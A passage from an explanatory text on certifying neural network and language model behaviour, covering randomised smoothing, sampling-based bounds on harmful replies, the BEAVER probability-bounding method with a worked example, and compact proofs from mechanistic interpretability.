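can then change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. The formula contains nothing about the network's size or architecture. But the certificate is for the vote and not for the original classifier, it can fail with a small probability because $p$ comes from sampling, and each answer takes many runs of the model. For text, the noise also goes into the embeddings, so the difficulty of relating a ball to changes of words remains.

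Another approach is to sample replies and estimate how often they are harmful. If 3,000 independent replies to a prompt include no harmful one, the probability of a harmful reply is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million replies, all harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims at guarantees about probabilities. It draws on earlier work on confidence intervals for rare events and methods for estimating how often language models produce rare outputs.

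*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds this probability without sampling. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so a program can explore the replies systematically. BEAVER keeps partial replies in a tree and repeatedly extends one of them. It uses an oracle, which can be any program that checks whether a reply satisfies the property.

For example, suppose the property is that a reply never contains the word "password":

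1. The model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "The" with probability 0.2 and other tokens with probability 0.1.
2. After "Sorry", the reply ends with probability 0.9. This gives a complete, acceptable reply with probability 0.63 and leaves 0.07 unresolved.
3. After "The", the next word is "password" with probability 0.5. This gives a violation with probability 0.10 and leaves another 0.10 unresolved.

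The acceptable replies have a total probability of at least 0.63, and the violations have at least 0.10. The remaining 0.27 is unresolved, so the probability of satisfying the property lies between 0.63 and 0.90. Each further extension can only narrow this range. The example follows the strategy that Wadhwa and colleagues call Max-$\mu$, which extends the most probable unresolved reply first. They prove that this strategy is optimal for reaching any required precision.

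BEAVER was tested on five language models and three safety tasks. It certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model. Proving that violations are likely is easier than proving that they are rare. In the example, three runs are enough to show that violations have a probability above 5%. Showing that they are rare requires checking a set of replies that together have almost all of the probability, and each long reply has very little. If every token of a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the entire reply has a probability of only 0.00003.

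Each BEAVER run also covers only a single prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues use random sampling to extend the guarantee to a distribution of prompts. For instance, if BEAVER showed that 300 randomly chosen prompts were all low-risk, we could be 95% confident that at least 99% of prompts from that distribution are low-risk. This is useful for ordinary users, but an attacker can search for the remaining 1%.

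### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) starts from such an explanation. If the explanation is correct, it can shorten a proof about the network, because the proof can treat many inputs as one case.

The test task was to output the largest number in a short sequence. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are about 16.8 million sequences. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The prover groups the sequences by their largest number and bounds how much the other numbers could affect the output in each group. This gives a lower bound on accuracy over all sequences, rather than a guarantee only for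 inputs near one example.

| Method | Inputs covered | What it guarantees | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | A set around one example | The prediction does not change | Proof |
| Randomised smoothing | A ball around one example | The majority vote does not change | High confidence |
| Sampling replies | One prompt | Bad replies are rarer than a stated limit | High confidence |
| BEAVER | One prompt | The probability lies between two limits | Proof |
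| Compact proofs | All inputs of a task | Accuracy is above a stated limit | Proof |

Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and applied them to small transformers trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore use proof length and bound tightness to test an explanation's quality, even if they don't need the certificate.

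Compact proofs lose precision on larger models, because an explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights and the prover has to assume the worst about the rest. The resulting errors have no known structure that would let them cancel, and they compound through the network. Gross and colleagues identify them as a key challenge. Bound propagation loses precision in much the same way, and a compact proof avoids this only to the extent that someone understands the model.
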